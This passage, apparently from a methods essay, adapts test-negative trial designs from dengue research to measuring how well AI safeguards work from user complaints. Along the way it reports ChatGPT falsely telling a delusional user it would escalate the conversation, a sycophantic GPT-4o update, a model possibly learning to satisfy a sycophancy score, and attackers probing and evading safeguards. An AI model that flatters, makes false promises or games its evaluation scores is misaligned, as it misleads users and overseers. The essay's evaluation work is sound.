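This failure arises partly because few incidents reach the news. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and the state's reports never produced the phase for such months, so the two sources could have agreed in at most 39 months. They did so in 13. The sources also cover different events, because the AIID includes incidents outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision, while the state records scrapes too minor to make the news. The state's phases come mostly from counts of collisions, so a month can look worse just because companies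 drove more.

Abraham and colleagues then read the AIID reports as a panel of experts might. They excluded Teslas, focused on California, and identified three turning points: Waymo's first reported incident in February 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in June 2022, and the October 2023 crash after which Cruise withdrew. They consider the last two to match important shifts in the state's data. Their statistical method found the nearest shifts in December 2021 and August 2023, so the match is loose for Cruise's arrival and closer for its withdrawal. Because they already knew the industry's history, this is a weak test of what a panel could learn from the database alone.

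As they acknowledge, their reading identified when companies put more or fewer cars on the road, not when the cars became more or less dangerous per mile. To measure danger per mile, they needed California's mileage data. AIID incidents per million miles appeared to fall between December 2020 and November 2024 while the raw count stayed flat, but the fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

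## Which AI reports could serve as test-negatives

Mileage and other usage data show how much people use an AI system, but not what share of harmed users complain or whether a new safeguard has changed that share. To account for differences in reporting, a trial would also need complaints about problems the safeguard doesn't affect, just as a dengue trial uses patients whose fevers have other causes.

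### From fevers to complaints

The parts of a dengue trial have fairly direct counterparts.

| Dengue trial | AI trial |
|---|---|
| A district with or without mosquito releases | A group of users with or without the safeguard |
| A fever that brings someone to a clinic | A complaint of a kind that the researchers define in advance |
| The blood test | An investigation of the record attached to the complaint |
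| Dengue | The harm that the safeguard targets |
| Other fevers | Similar complaints that the safeguard cannot affect |

For the chatbot whose maker adds a filter and a warning to prevent dangerous medical advice, the trial could accept any complaint that an answer about health was wrong. Pharmacists would read the transcripts and classify complaints about dangerous advice as test-positives and complaints about harmless mistakes as test-negatives. Dai and colleagues point out that some reports will not contain enough information to reproduce the problem. The pharmacists would have to leave those out, as the Yogyakarta researchers left out patients who fitted neither definition, and check that the excluded reports were equally common in both arms.

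Researchers should investigate all complaints or a random sample, as Ozasa and Fukushima recommend for patients, because the choice must not depend on the safeguard or on how serious a complaint looks. A company's safety staff would probably prefer to investigate the most alarming complaints first. If they also searched hardest for failures of the new safeguard, they would find extra test-positives in the treated arm.

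Delay in noticing harm is another difficulty. According to Ozasa and Fukushima, the design works for flu and rotavirus because patients tend to see a doctor soon after symptoms start. A chatbot user may take a year to discover that tax advice was wrong. By then the user may have read about the safeguard in the news, or the company may have given it to everyone.

### How large the bias can be

Without the design's two assumptions (no effect on other complaints, and an equal change in reporting for both kinds), the ratios between the arms are

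ratio of target reports = people × relative risk × change in reporting of target harms

ratio of other reports = people × change in how often other complaints arise × change in reporting of other complaints

Each "change" is the treated arm's figure divided by the control arm's, so 1 means no change. Dividing the first line by the second gives

odds ratio = relative risk × (change in reporting of target harms ÷ change in reporting of other complaints) ÷ change in how often other complaints arise

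The table applies this formula to some invented safeguards.

| Safeguard | Relative risk | Reporting of target harms | Reporting of other complaints | Other complaints arise | Odds ratio | Apparent efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless filter that refuses more requests | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 20% |
| Filter that halves harm, with a new warning | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.67 | 33% |
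| Same filter and warning, with more refusals | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 0.53 | 47% |
| Filter that halves harm, with a better report button | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |

The useless filter in the first row refuses harmless requests, which annoys users and makes them complain more. Suppose users in the control arm send in 100 reports of the target harm and 400 other complaints, while users in the treated arm send in 100 and 500. The target harm then makes up a smaller share of complaints in the treated arm, although there is just as much of it.

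In the second row, the warning makes people more alert to the target harm. People in the treated arm experience half as much harm but report it 60% more often, so they send in 80 target reports, along with 480 other complaints. The test-negatives correct part of the bias, since the target reports alone would give an estimated reduction of only 20%. In the third row, the estimate is almost right because two errors happen to nearly cancel.

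Safeguards do cause complaints. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that moves sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a different model. According to The Decoder, users objected that even harmless romantic language could trigger the switch. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* that a new classifier in Claude Fable 5 flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Dai and colleagues also worry about "review bombing", in which a crowd floods a system with negative reports. Users who dislike a safeguard could do this in protest.

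The size of this bias depends on the share of refusal complaints among the test-negatives. If 40 of the control arm's 400 test-negatives are refusal complaints and the safeguard triples that number to 120, the treated arm has 480 test-negatives, and a useless safeguard appears to prevent 17% of harm. The bias can also change during a trial. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an update reduced biology-related "fallbacks", in which a less capable model takes over, by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. If a similar update removed 85% of the 80 extra refusal complaints, the apparent efficacy would drop from 17% to 3%.

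The complaints that most resemble reports of the target harm are often the ones a safeguard is most likely to affect. Researchers could exclude complaints about refusals, but that may not be enough when the safeguard passes a question to a weaker model, because the weaker model may also make ordinary mistakes more often. Complaints about topics that the safeguard never touches, such as film recommendations, would avoid this problem. But a warning about medical advice may affect how readily people report bad medical answers without affecting how readily they report bad film recommendations.

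### Three constructed cases

Of the three cases in the table, software flaws come closest to dengue, and flags from chatbot users are the furthest from it.

| Reports | Can the reporter recognise the target harm? | What could change the number of other reports? | Is the reporter the treated user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chatbot replies | Usually | Refusals and weaker replacement answers | Usually |
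| Frauds, some of them AI-made | Often not | Scammers who switch methods | No |
| Software flaws, some in AI-written code | Rarely | Developers who write more code themselves | No |

**Chatbot users.** Unlike the dengue patients whom Wang and colleagues call "blinded", someone who flags a chatbot's reply has just read it.

Two experiments for Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, show how much this can matter. *Ofcom online trials* (Ratajczak, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a mock video platform on which 2,400 adults each saw three neutral videos, such as a recipe for vegan pancakes, and three potentially harmful ones, such as vaccine misinformation. When the report option was in a menu, 2% of participants reported at least one harmful video. A visible flag raised this to 6%, and adding a prompt to report, shown to anyone who disliked or commented on a video, raised it to 22%. Each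 of these three groups made only two reports of neutral videos.

Ofcom's *Boosting users’ safety online* (2023) describes a similar experiment with 2,862 people. Some had to complete a short tutorial that explained the platform's buttons and gave reporting no more emphasis than liking or sharing. The share who reported a harmful video was 4% without a tutorial and 23% with an interactive one. None of the tutorials increased reports of neutral videos.

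In both experiments every group saw the same number of harmful videos, so the true relative risk was one. A researcher who used the neutral videos as test-negatives in the 2022 experiment would have concluded that the prompt increased harm about elevenfold. That figure is very rough because it rests on two neutral reports in each group, and Ratajczak and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from such small counts. It is also an extreme case, because people have no reason to report a neutral video such as a pancake recipe. The participants also knew they were in an experiment, which may have made them more responsive. Still, in both experiments a change to the interface greatly increased reports of recognizably harmful videos, with no similar increase for the other videos.

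The chatbot can also affect whether a user files a report. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses the transcripts of Allan Brooks, whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged for nearly a month. When Brooks eventually wrote that OpenAI needed to know about this, ChatGPT falsely replied that it would escalate the conversation for review. A user who believes such a reply has no reason to file a real report. If a safeguard moved these conversations to a model that didn't make this false promise, reports of delusions could rise while other complaints stayed the same.

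The best test-negatives for a chatbot are probably mistakes that users notice but whose severity they cannot judge. A layperson may discover that an answer gave the wrong dose without knowing whether the error was dangerous. This works less well for people the advice has already injured, because they know the error was dangerous.

**Fraud victims.** Suppose a company sells a voice generator and adds a safeguard against cloning other people's voices. A woman who sent money to a caller posing as her grandson can't tell whether the voice was cloned or acted, so she will probably report the call to her bank either way. Investigators check a recording of the call for the generator's hidden watermark, or compare it with the company's records of the audio it has produced. Calls that match are test-positives, and other impersonation calls are test-negatives. Many victims will have no recording, so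 investigators could classify only some of the complaints.

The company's user here is the scammer, not the victim. If the company gave the safeguard to half of its accounts, each call with a cloned voice would belong to one of the two arms, but calls by human actors would belong to neither, so the researchers could not calculate an odds ratio. They would hardly need one. Victims don't know which arm the scammer's account is in, so they should be equally ready to report calls from both, and the company could compare the numbers of traced calls directly. This would fail if the safeguard changed the calls in a way that affected reporting, for instance by leaving only poor clones that people recognise and report more often.

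Test-negatives become useful if the company assigns the safeguard by where the victims live, perhaps by blocking calls to certain area codes. Every impersonation complaint then belongs to a trial arm. Local news about the measure might change how readily people report, but victims who can't tell the two kinds of call apart should change their reporting equally for both.

However, scammers can switch methods. Suppose the control areas have 1,000 frauds with this generator and 4,000 others. In the treated areas the safeguard stops 500 of the 1,000, and the scammers replace them all with human callers or a rival's generator. The treated areas have 500 frauds with this generator and 4,500 others, which gives an odds ratio of 0.44. The trial would estimate 56% efficacy, slightly above the true 50% reduction in frauds with this generator, even though the total number of frauds had not changed.

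**Software flaws.** A company that sells an AI coding assistant could test a safeguard that checks the assistant's code for security flaws by activating it in half of its customers' projects. People who use the finished software would report flaws, and investigators would use each project's change history to see whether the assistant or a human wrote the faulty lines. Flaws in the assistant's code would be the test-positives, and flaws in human-written code would be the test-negatives.

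The people who report the flaws normally don't know who wrote the code or whether the project had the safeguard. The trial should leave out reports from the project's own developers, who may know both. Each report also belongs to an arm of the trial, because it concerns a particular project.

The safeguard could still increase the amount of human-written code, since developers may write more themselves if it makes the assistant slow or overcautious. Suppose that without the safeguard, the assistant and the humans would each write 100,000 lines, with one reported flaw per 1,000 lines. The safeguard halves the assistant's flaw rate, but developers now write 20,000 of the lines the assistant would have written.

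| | Flaws in the assistant's code | Flaws in human-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Without the safeguard | 100 | 100 |
| With the safeguard | 40 | 120 |

The odds ratio is 0.33, an apparent efficacy of 67%, but the assistant's flaws per line fell by only 50%, and the total number of flaws fell by only 20%.

Flaws in code from before the trial would make better test-negatives. The safeguard can't have affected how many old flaws the developers created, and users rarely know how old the faulty lines are. With old flaws as test-negatives, the trial would estimate an efficacy of 60%, which matches the true fall in the assistant's flaws from 100 to 40. Part of that fall occurred because the assistant wrote less code. The estimate would be less accurate if the safeguard also led the assistant to repair old code. The change history may not always show whether a flaw came from the assistant, since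 developers often edit its suggestions.

### Hiding the arm from investigators

Someone who reads a transcript may be able to tell whether the safeguard was active, whereas a laboratory test isn't influenced by knowing which district a blood sample came from. Fable 5 now shows a notice when it passes a suspected "distillation" request (an attempt to use its answers to train another model) to the older Claude Opus 4.8, WinBuzzer (2026) reports. ChatGPT's safety system can switch models for a single message, according to a statement by the product's head reproduced in Willison (2025). Users don't get a notice, but ChatGPT names the active model if they ask, so a transcript may contain that answer.

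A hidden safeguard would be easier to evaluate, because neither users nor investigators would see it. But companies may not be able to keep it hidden. Anthropic originally concealed its distillation safeguard, and researchers objected that secretly worse answers could distort their own evaluations. The company apologised and made it visible, telling Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It also said users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

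Investigators who know which arm a report came from may decide borderline cases in a new safeguard's favour. Suppose the safeguard has no effect, and each arm produces 100 reports of the target harm and 400 other complaints. The investigators recognise 90 of the target harms in the control arm but only 75 in the treated arm, and count the rest as other complaints. The odds ratio is then (75/425) ÷ (90/410), or 0.80, so the safeguard appears to prevent 20% of the target harm.

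To reduce this risk, one group of staff could remove the safeguard's notices, the model names and the dates before another group classifies the complaints. The first group could also pass on only the part of the conversation that the user complained about. Some clues will remain, because a replacement model may write in a recognisable style and a refusal is hard to disguise.

A language model could apply the same written instructions to every complaint, which would remove differences between investigators. It may still respond to the same clues they do, so the staff would have to edit the transcripts for it too. The researchers would also need to measure the model's error rates separately in each arm.

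The researchers can check whether the masking worked by asking the investigators to guess which arm each complaint came from. They should score the guesses separately for each verdict, because if the safeguard works, an investigator could beat chance just by guessing "control" for every dangerous answer. The researchers could also copy some control transcripts, insert the safeguard's notice into the copies, and give the originals and the copies to different investigators. If the copies receive milder verdicts, the difference measures how much the notice influences the classification.

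### Checks during the trial

Flu researchers sometimes compare cases with more than one control group, as in *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness Estimates among US Department of Defense Adult Beneficiaries*. Others define the control group strictly. *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness During the 2023/2024 Season* describes a study in Northern Ireland that used only controls with another confirmed infection and excluded anyone with Covid. The strict definition was meant to keep out patients who had taken a flu test for reasons unrelated to a respiratory illness.

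An AI trial could use harmless medical mistakes, mistakes on other topics, and complaints about refusals as three separate test-negative groups, and calculate an odds ratio with each. If the first two give an efficacy of about 50% and the third gives 70%, the safeguard has probably caused extra refusals. Agreement among the three estimates would be reassuring but not conclusive, because a warning could make users more likely to report the target harm but not other problems, which would bias all three estimates equally.

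*Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* offers a more formal method for observational studies. It uses further variables, such as vaccination history, to correct for hidden differences between people, provided the disease is rare. An AI company that can randomise could take a simpler approach and show a third group of users the safeguard's warning without the filter. Any change in that group's odds ratio would come from the warning, which might also prevent some harm by making people more careful.

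**Reports from before the rollout** show whether the two arms already differed, as the pre-trial dengue records did in Singapore. They can't show how people will react to the safeguard, but they may show how people reacted to an earlier change. If the company once moved its report button, it can check whether reports of the target harm and other complaints rose by the same factor. If one rose by 60% and the other by 20%, it would be a poor assumption that the safeguard will change people's reporting of both equally. Equal rises would be weaker evidence for that assumption than unequal rises are against it, because a warning may affect people differently from a button.

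**Planted events.** Researchers can measure the change in reporting directly by placing the same number of known problems in each arm and counting how many are reported. The Ofcom experiments did this with videos. Planting dangerous medical advice in a live service would be unethical, but a software company could plant harmless flaws, and a chatbot company could recruit volunteers to use a simulated version of its product.

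A trial would need many planted events because most people don't report problems. If users report 2% of them, 1,000 events in each arm yield about 20 reports per arm. When both arms have the same reporting rate, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of their rates then runs from about 0.54 to 1.85. With 10,000 events in each arm, it runs from about 0.82 to 1.21. The events must also resemble the target harm, since reports of harmless flaws may be a poor guide to how people react to serious ones.

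A company could ask a random sample of users in each arm whether they had recently received a bad answer, whether they reported it, and if not, why. In an Ofcom article republished by Wired-Gov, two in ten people said they had reported the last potentially harmful content they encountered, far more than the 2% to 4% who reported anything in the experiments' control groups. People may exaggerate how often they report, but the experiments also used fairly mild videos for ethical reasons, which may have reduced reporting.

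People's reasons for not reporting can reveal a change in reporting. In the 2023 experiment, Ofcom asked participants to report another harmful video, and 41% of those without a tutorial did so, compared with 60% of those who had completed the interactive tutorial. Among those who skipped the video instead, 41% without a tutorial said they didn't know how to report it, compared with 20% with the interactive tutorial. A similar difference between the arms of an AI trial would show that the safeguard had taught people to report. But surveys can't detect harms that users never noticed.

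Dai and colleagues cite studies of reporting systems in which groups of people differed in how often they reported each kind of problem. Randomisation balances these reporting habits at the start of a trial. The survey should therefore focus on what changed afterwards, and the company should avoid publishing running totals of complaints, because these could encourage users to report whatever harm is in the news.

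**Sensitivity analysis.** These checks will rarely prove that the assumptions hold exactly, but they can narrow the range of plausible errors. Researchers can then solve the bias formula for the true efficacy at each value in that range. The table shows the results for a trial with an odds ratio of 0.5, or an apparent efficacy of 50%.

| Change in reporting of target harms ÷ change for other complaints | True efficacy if other complaints arise equally often | True efficacy if the safeguard causes 25% more of them |
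|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | −25% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 22% |
| 1 | 50% | 38% |
| 1.33 | 63% | 53% |

The safeguard would be useless if reporting of the target harm had fallen to half its usual level while other reporting stayed the same. If the planted events and surveys rule out a ratio below 0.8, and the safeguard causes at most 25% more other complaints, the true efficacy is at least 22%. This calculation leaves out chance, so the researchers should repeat it for both ends of the confidence interval.

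*Sensitivity Analysis for the Test-Negative Design* (Kundu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) presents a more elaborate method for observational studies. It would suit an optional safety setting, where careful users may switch the setting on and also report more problems. The test-negative design works perfectly if everyone who reports is equally careful. The method instead lets the researcher choose a maximum share, δ, of people in the data who differ from the rest. A second number, Γ, limits how much they can differ. If Γ is 2, each combination of exposure and test result must be between half and twice as common among these people as among the others.

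Suppose users with the setting send in 50 reports of the target harm and 400 other reports, and users without it send in 100 and 400, so the odds ratio is again 0.5. If δ is 5% and Γ is unlimited, the true odds ratio for the careful users could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.95, because the unusual 5%, about 47 reports, could all be in one of the four groups. A Γ of 2 rules this out and narrows the range to between 0.44 and 0.56.

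Researchers can use measured characteristics to choose plausible values. Kundu and colleagues re-analysed US data on Covid vaccines. The estimated efficacy was 92%, both against hospital admissions and against visits to emergency departments or urgent care clinics. They checked how much the results differed by age, ethnic group and chronic illness, and assumed that hidden differences were no larger. With δ at 30%, the efficacy was still at least about 88% for admissions and 82% for the other visits. The drop from 92% to 82% means the odds ratio rises from 0.08 to 0.18, and an increase by the same factor would eliminate an apparent efficacy of 50%.

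The method assumes that vaccination affects whether someone takes a test only by changing whether and how they fall ill. This assumption is a bigger limitation for AI safeguards than for vaccines, because a visible warning can change whether users report a problem even when the problem is the same. A trial of such a warning therefore needs the simpler calculation, with a separate allowance for the change in reporting.

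## Randomly assigning safeguards in a live service

Online companies routinely test product changes with A/B tests, in which they randomly give some users a new version and others the old one, then compare what the users do. A trial of a safeguard could use the same software, but the company would first have to decide what to randomise.

### What to randomise

| Unit | Main advantage | Main cost |
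|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Very many units | The same user meets both versions |
| Account | Each account gets a consistent service | People open second accounts |
| Customer organisation | Colleagues all get the same version | Far fewer units, and it leaves out private users |
| Region | Victims who live there belong to an arm, even if they never use the service | Very few units |
| Start date | Everyone gets the safeguard in the end | Other things change during the rollout |

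Randomising by conversation gives the most precise comparison of single answers. However, a user whose request is refused can start a new conversation and may get the version without the safeguard. This design also can't measure a harm that builds up over weeks, such as emotional dependence, because the user has had both versions.

Microsoft sometimes randomises by "tenant", a group of users who need a consistent experience, such as a company or a school. The cost is statistical, because people in the same organisation behave alike. The usual approximation is

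effective number of users = actual number ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where m is the number of users per organisation and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between organisations. If 200 organisations have 500 users each and ρ is 0.02, the 100,000 users are worth only about 9,100 independent ones.

### How effects cross between arms

An ordinary analysis assumes that treating one participant does not affect another's outcome. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that social media violate this assumption by design, because what one user does shapes what others see. Mosquitoes and travelling residents caused the same problem in Yogyakarta.

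People with several accounts are the equivalent of residents who travel. *In Suspense About Suspensions* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025) describes two experiments on the gaming platform Roblox that randomly varied how long users were suspended for breaking the rules. The experiments randomised people instead of accounts, using Roblox's system for linking accounts to a person. While a one-day suspension was still running, it reduced reoffending by only 33% compared with a one-hour suspension. The reduction should have been close to 100% if nobody could get around a suspension, so many users had probably switched to another account.

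Companies can't always link a user's accounts. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had shut down the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for breaking its rules. But the shooter had opened a second one, which the company discovered only after police released the shooter's name, according to the Canadian news channel CP24 (2026). Whether ChatGPT contributed to the attack is a separate question. In a trial, a user could have accounts in both arms without the company knowing, and the people a user harms may be in neither arm.

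Attackers also move between AI companies' services. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed it had disrupted a malicious actor Anthropic had recently flagged. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such actors may use different models at different points in their work.

This kind of movement can exaggerate a safeguard's effect, because attackers look for the arm without it. Mosquitoes moving between arms in Yogyakarta caused the opposite bias by making the arms more alike. Suppose each arm has 100 fraudsters, and a filter blocks half of those in the treated arm. The 50 blocked fraudsters open new accounts until they get one without the filter. The treated arm now has 50 active fraudsters and the control arm has 150, so the filter appears to prevent 67% of fraud, even though all 200 fraudsters are still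 active. Test-negatives would not correct this bias, because the number of other complaints in each arm hasn't changed.

Shared outputs are more like the mosquitoes, because they can spread between arms. If a control user posts a chatbot's dangerous instructions on a public forum, treated users can read them there, and the difference between the arms shrinks.

Arms can also affect each other through training data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls this "symbiosis bias" in A/B tests where two recommendation algorithms learn from the same pool of user behaviour. In another field experiment, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), only 10% of users got the intervention, which limited its influence on the shared system, but the paper still treats its estimates as lower bounds. Chatbots can have the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5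 System Card* (2025) describes a router that picks a model for each request and keeps learning from signals such as users switching models. If a safeguard moved people to a model they disliked and they switched back, the router might start to treat control users differently too.

A company can reduce some of this interference by randomising groups of people who interact. Min, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*, did this at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, using software that builds clusters of similar size and minimises the links between them. Clustering makes the estimates less precise, so they used data on users' earlier behaviour to recover some of the loss. A company can also log how much of each user's activity took place under the safeguard, though only on its own service. It could then use the random assignment as an instrument for that exposure,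 as Wang and colleagues did with exposure to *Wolbachia*.

### Published field experiments

No published trial of an AI safeguard appears to have combined random assignment with a test-negative comparison of user reports. The closest experiments were run on large online platforms, and one was run on ChatGPT.

| Service and year | Users | What the company randomised | Source of the outcome | Main result |
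|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nextdoor, 2022 | 100,000 | A filter for comments that members had reported | Logs and member reports | 12% fewer views of offensive comments |
| Nextdoor, 2023–24 | 100,000 | A filter for posts and comments that software scored as toxic | Logs and software scores | 95% fewer views of offensive posts |
| Roblox, 2024, first offence in a month | 511,304 | A suspension of one day instead of one hour | Enforcement records | 6.7% lower reoffence rate |
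| Roblox, 2024, second offence in a month | 262,745 | A suspension of three days instead of one | Enforcement records | 8.1% lower reoffence rate |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | Not given | GPT-5 instead of GPT-4o | A random sample of responses | 69% less sycophancy for free users, 75% for paying users |

The Roblox experiments are the closest to a trial based on reports. Every suspension followed a report from another user, and one outcome was the number of new reports against each offender. After a first offence, the longer suspension reduced this number by 4.6%. The players who filed those reports had no obvious way to know how long the offender's last suspension had been, so they should have been equally willing to report in both arms. The raw count of reports is therefore more trustworthy than it would be for a visible safeguard.

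Part of the fall in reoffending came from keeping people out of the game for longer. The reduction was 5.7% two weeks after the start of a first-offence suspension and 3.1% after three weeks. Gleason and colleagues found no strong evidence that a suspension worked less well on people whose friends had received lighter penalties (p = 0.15).

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports the two trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. The 2022 filter acted only after a member had reported a comment, by which time many people had already read it. The later filter scored posts as soon as they appeared. Neither filter changed how often members visited, how much they posted, or how much offensive material they wrote.

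The 2023–24 trial shows how user reports can mislead. Members with the filter saw 95% fewer offensive posts, but the number of posts they reported did not fall. Offensive posts were a tiny share of what people saw, and members can report a post for many other reasons. A researcher with only the raw number of reports would have concluded that the filter did nothing. Although the trial randomised 100,000 people, members in the control arm also reported more than twice as many posts as those in the other arm before the filter started, probably because a few people filed a large share of the reports.

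Other evidence is more limited. Roblox (2026) announced that warnings and time-outs in its text chat led to 5% fewer filtered messages and 6% fewer penalties from abuse reports, but did not give the size of the experiments. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a field study of risk warnings inside chatbots, had 45 users. Companies choose which of their experiments to publish, so the published results may be more favourable than the unpublished ones.

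### The sycophancy update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had passed a randomised test. The update was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tests a new model before launch. It gives the model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers shown side by side, and their patterns of use. The update did well on these measures. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the people who tried it preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone said that the update felt off, but the company relied on the measurements.

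The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI started to restore the previous version on 28 April, after users complained about absurd flattery.

The randomisation probably worked, since nothing suggests that the two groups of users differed. The test failed because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. OpenAI had made this worse by adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, so the test partly measured whether that training had worked. The company's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and it concedes that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals".

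Counting reports probably would not have caught the problem, despite the complaints after the launch. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed user discussions of the behaviour and found serious concern in about 9.5% of them and positive feelings in about 10%. The people most at risk may also be the least likely to complain, because the chatbot tells them they are right.

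Test-negatives would not correct the bias if an update changes how often users flag the harm itself. Suppose the old version gives 10,000 harmfully flattering answers and users flag 2% of them, while the new version gives 20,000 and users flag only 0.5%, because the flattery is more convincing. The company receives 200 flags from the control arm and 100 from the treated arm. If each arm also sends 400 complaints about factual mistakes, the odds ratio is 0.5, so the update appears to have halved the number of harmful answers when it actually doubled it.

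A short test can also miss harm that takes time to develop. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes an experiment that randomly assigned 1,400 recruited adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to none. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. As the title indicates, the harm was to their relations with other people, which a rating of a single answer would not record. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but a user can stay satisfied for a long time with a chatbot that is doing harm.

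OpenAI's test of GPT-5 a few months later used a more relevant outcome. It measured how common sycophancy was in a random sample of responses from early A/B tests, which doesn't depend on whether anyone complains. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, so the 69% and 75% reductions are the effect of changing the whole model. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a training signal for GPT-5. If it used a similar score in the A/B tests, part of the measured reduction may come from the model learning to satisfy the score rather than to flatter less.

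The choice of control matters too, because an A/B test against a flawed version can show only whether the new version is better or worse than the flawed one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored in April was itself too sycophantic, as the company's chief executive acknowledged at the time.

### A staggered rollout

Companies often release a change gradually. If a company randomised the order in which regions or customer organisations received the change, and left enough time between steps, the rollout would be a stepped-wedge trial. OpenAI's two-day rollout in April 2025 would have been far too quick for this.

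Such a trial would be more informative than the usual before-and-after comparison. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported that responses falling short of the company's standards had become 65% to 80% less common across several mental health topics. The company had updated the model, but it had also expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. The report describes no randomly assigned control group, so the separate effect of each change is unknown.

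The 2022 Nextdoor trial shows how misleading a before-and-after comparison can be. After the filter began, members who had it wrote, on average, roughly 60% more comments that others reported as hurtful. Members in the control arm wrote about a third more, and the difference between the arms could easily have been due to chance.

Comparing each region only with others in the same week, as the dengue version of the design does, cancels out changes that affect all regions equally, but three threats to the comparison remain.

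Updates to the model may change how well the safeguard works. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or one every ten weeks. A trial with nine two-week periods would last 18 weeks and probably include one or two updates at that rate. If a filter halves the harm from the old model, but the new model rarely gives harmful answers even without it, the estimate will depend on when the update arrived. The company should at least record the model version for every report and avoid rolling out updates in the same order as the safeguard.

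News can change both reporting and the safeguards. After the Tumbler Ridge killings, OpenAI wrote to Canada's AI minister to announce immediate changes. If a company had been randomising regions at the time, Canadian regions might have received new safeguards outside the plan, and Canadian users might have become more alert to the danger. A company under such pressure may also give the safeguard to everyone at once, which ends the comparison.

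Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) observes that persistent actors continuously test the company's safeguards and try to get around them. A safeguard against attackers may therefore work best on its first day, whereas *Wolbachia* took months to reach its full effect. Suppose four regions get a filter one month apart, and the filter stops 60% of misuse in a region's first month, 40% in its second and 20% from then on. In the three months that have both treated and untreated regions, the average efficacy is 60%, 50% and 40%, or 50% overall, but the lasting efficacy is only 20%. If attackers share what they learn, the filter may already be weak when it reaches the last region. Separate estimates for each month since a region got the filter would reveal the decline, though each would be less precise.

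### Withholding a safeguard

A control arm means that some people go without a measure that might have protected them. The usual defence in medicine is that nobody yet knows whether the measure works, and the same is true of many AI safeguards. The Nextdoor filters, for example, did not reduce the amount of offensive material people wrote, although platforms often hope such filters will. A safeguard can also do harm, for instance by blocking an answer to a frightened person's question about an overdose. A company that releases an untested safeguard to everyone is experimenting too, but without a control arm it will learn much less. If the rollout has to be gradual anyway, as with the typhoid vaccine in Navi Mumbai, drawing lots for the order deprives nobody of anything they would otherwise have had.

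This defence weakens as the evidence for a safeguard grows and the harm becomes more serious. If laboratory tests strongly suggest that a new model handles suicidal users better, it is hard to justify keeping some of them on the old one for months to get a precise estimate. A company could set a rule in advance for ending the trial early, but if the harm is rare, the trial might finish before the rule could apply.

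Consent is harder to obtain than in a clinic. Roblox relied on its terms of service, which cover product experiments, and about 30% of the people in its two experiments were aged 13 to 16. Yale University's ethics board approved the Nextdoor studies in May 2023 and October 2024, each time after the company had begun randomising members. Asking every user for specific consent would be more respectful, but it would tell them about the safeguard, which could change what they report. It would also not obtain consent from the people whom users harm. In Roblox's first experiment, offenders given the shorter suspension received an average of 4.57 further reports each. A 4.6% reduction across the roughly 255,000 people in that arm would have meant about 54,000 fewer reports. Any harm behind those reports fell on other players, many of whom were not in the experiment.

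Gleason and colleagues argue that the benefits greatly outweighed the possible harm. They had excluded extremely serious violations, and everyone in the experiments received some suspension. Comparing two active safeguards avoids leaving anyone unprotected, and it suits a company that has already decided to act and wants to know which option works better. But the difference between two safeguards is usually smaller than the difference between one safeguard and none, and so harder to detect. The comparison also can't show whether either safeguard works. In the Roblox experiments, a one-day suspension prevented more offences than a one-hour suspension, but there was no unsuspended group for measuring how many offences the one-hour suspension prevented.

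## Reports or usage logs: how much data rare harms need

The number of cases a trial needs largely determines how long it has to withhold a safeguard. For the Yogyakarta dengue trial, Anders and colleagues estimated that 400 dengue cases and 1,600 test-negative patients would give a more than 80% chance of finding a statistically significant effect if the mosquitoes halved dengue. The protocol of the Singapore trial, *Assessing the efficacy of male Wolbachia-infected mosquito deployments to reduce dengue incidence*, uses the same numbers of cases and test-negative patients.

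### Why the dengue trials needed 400 cases

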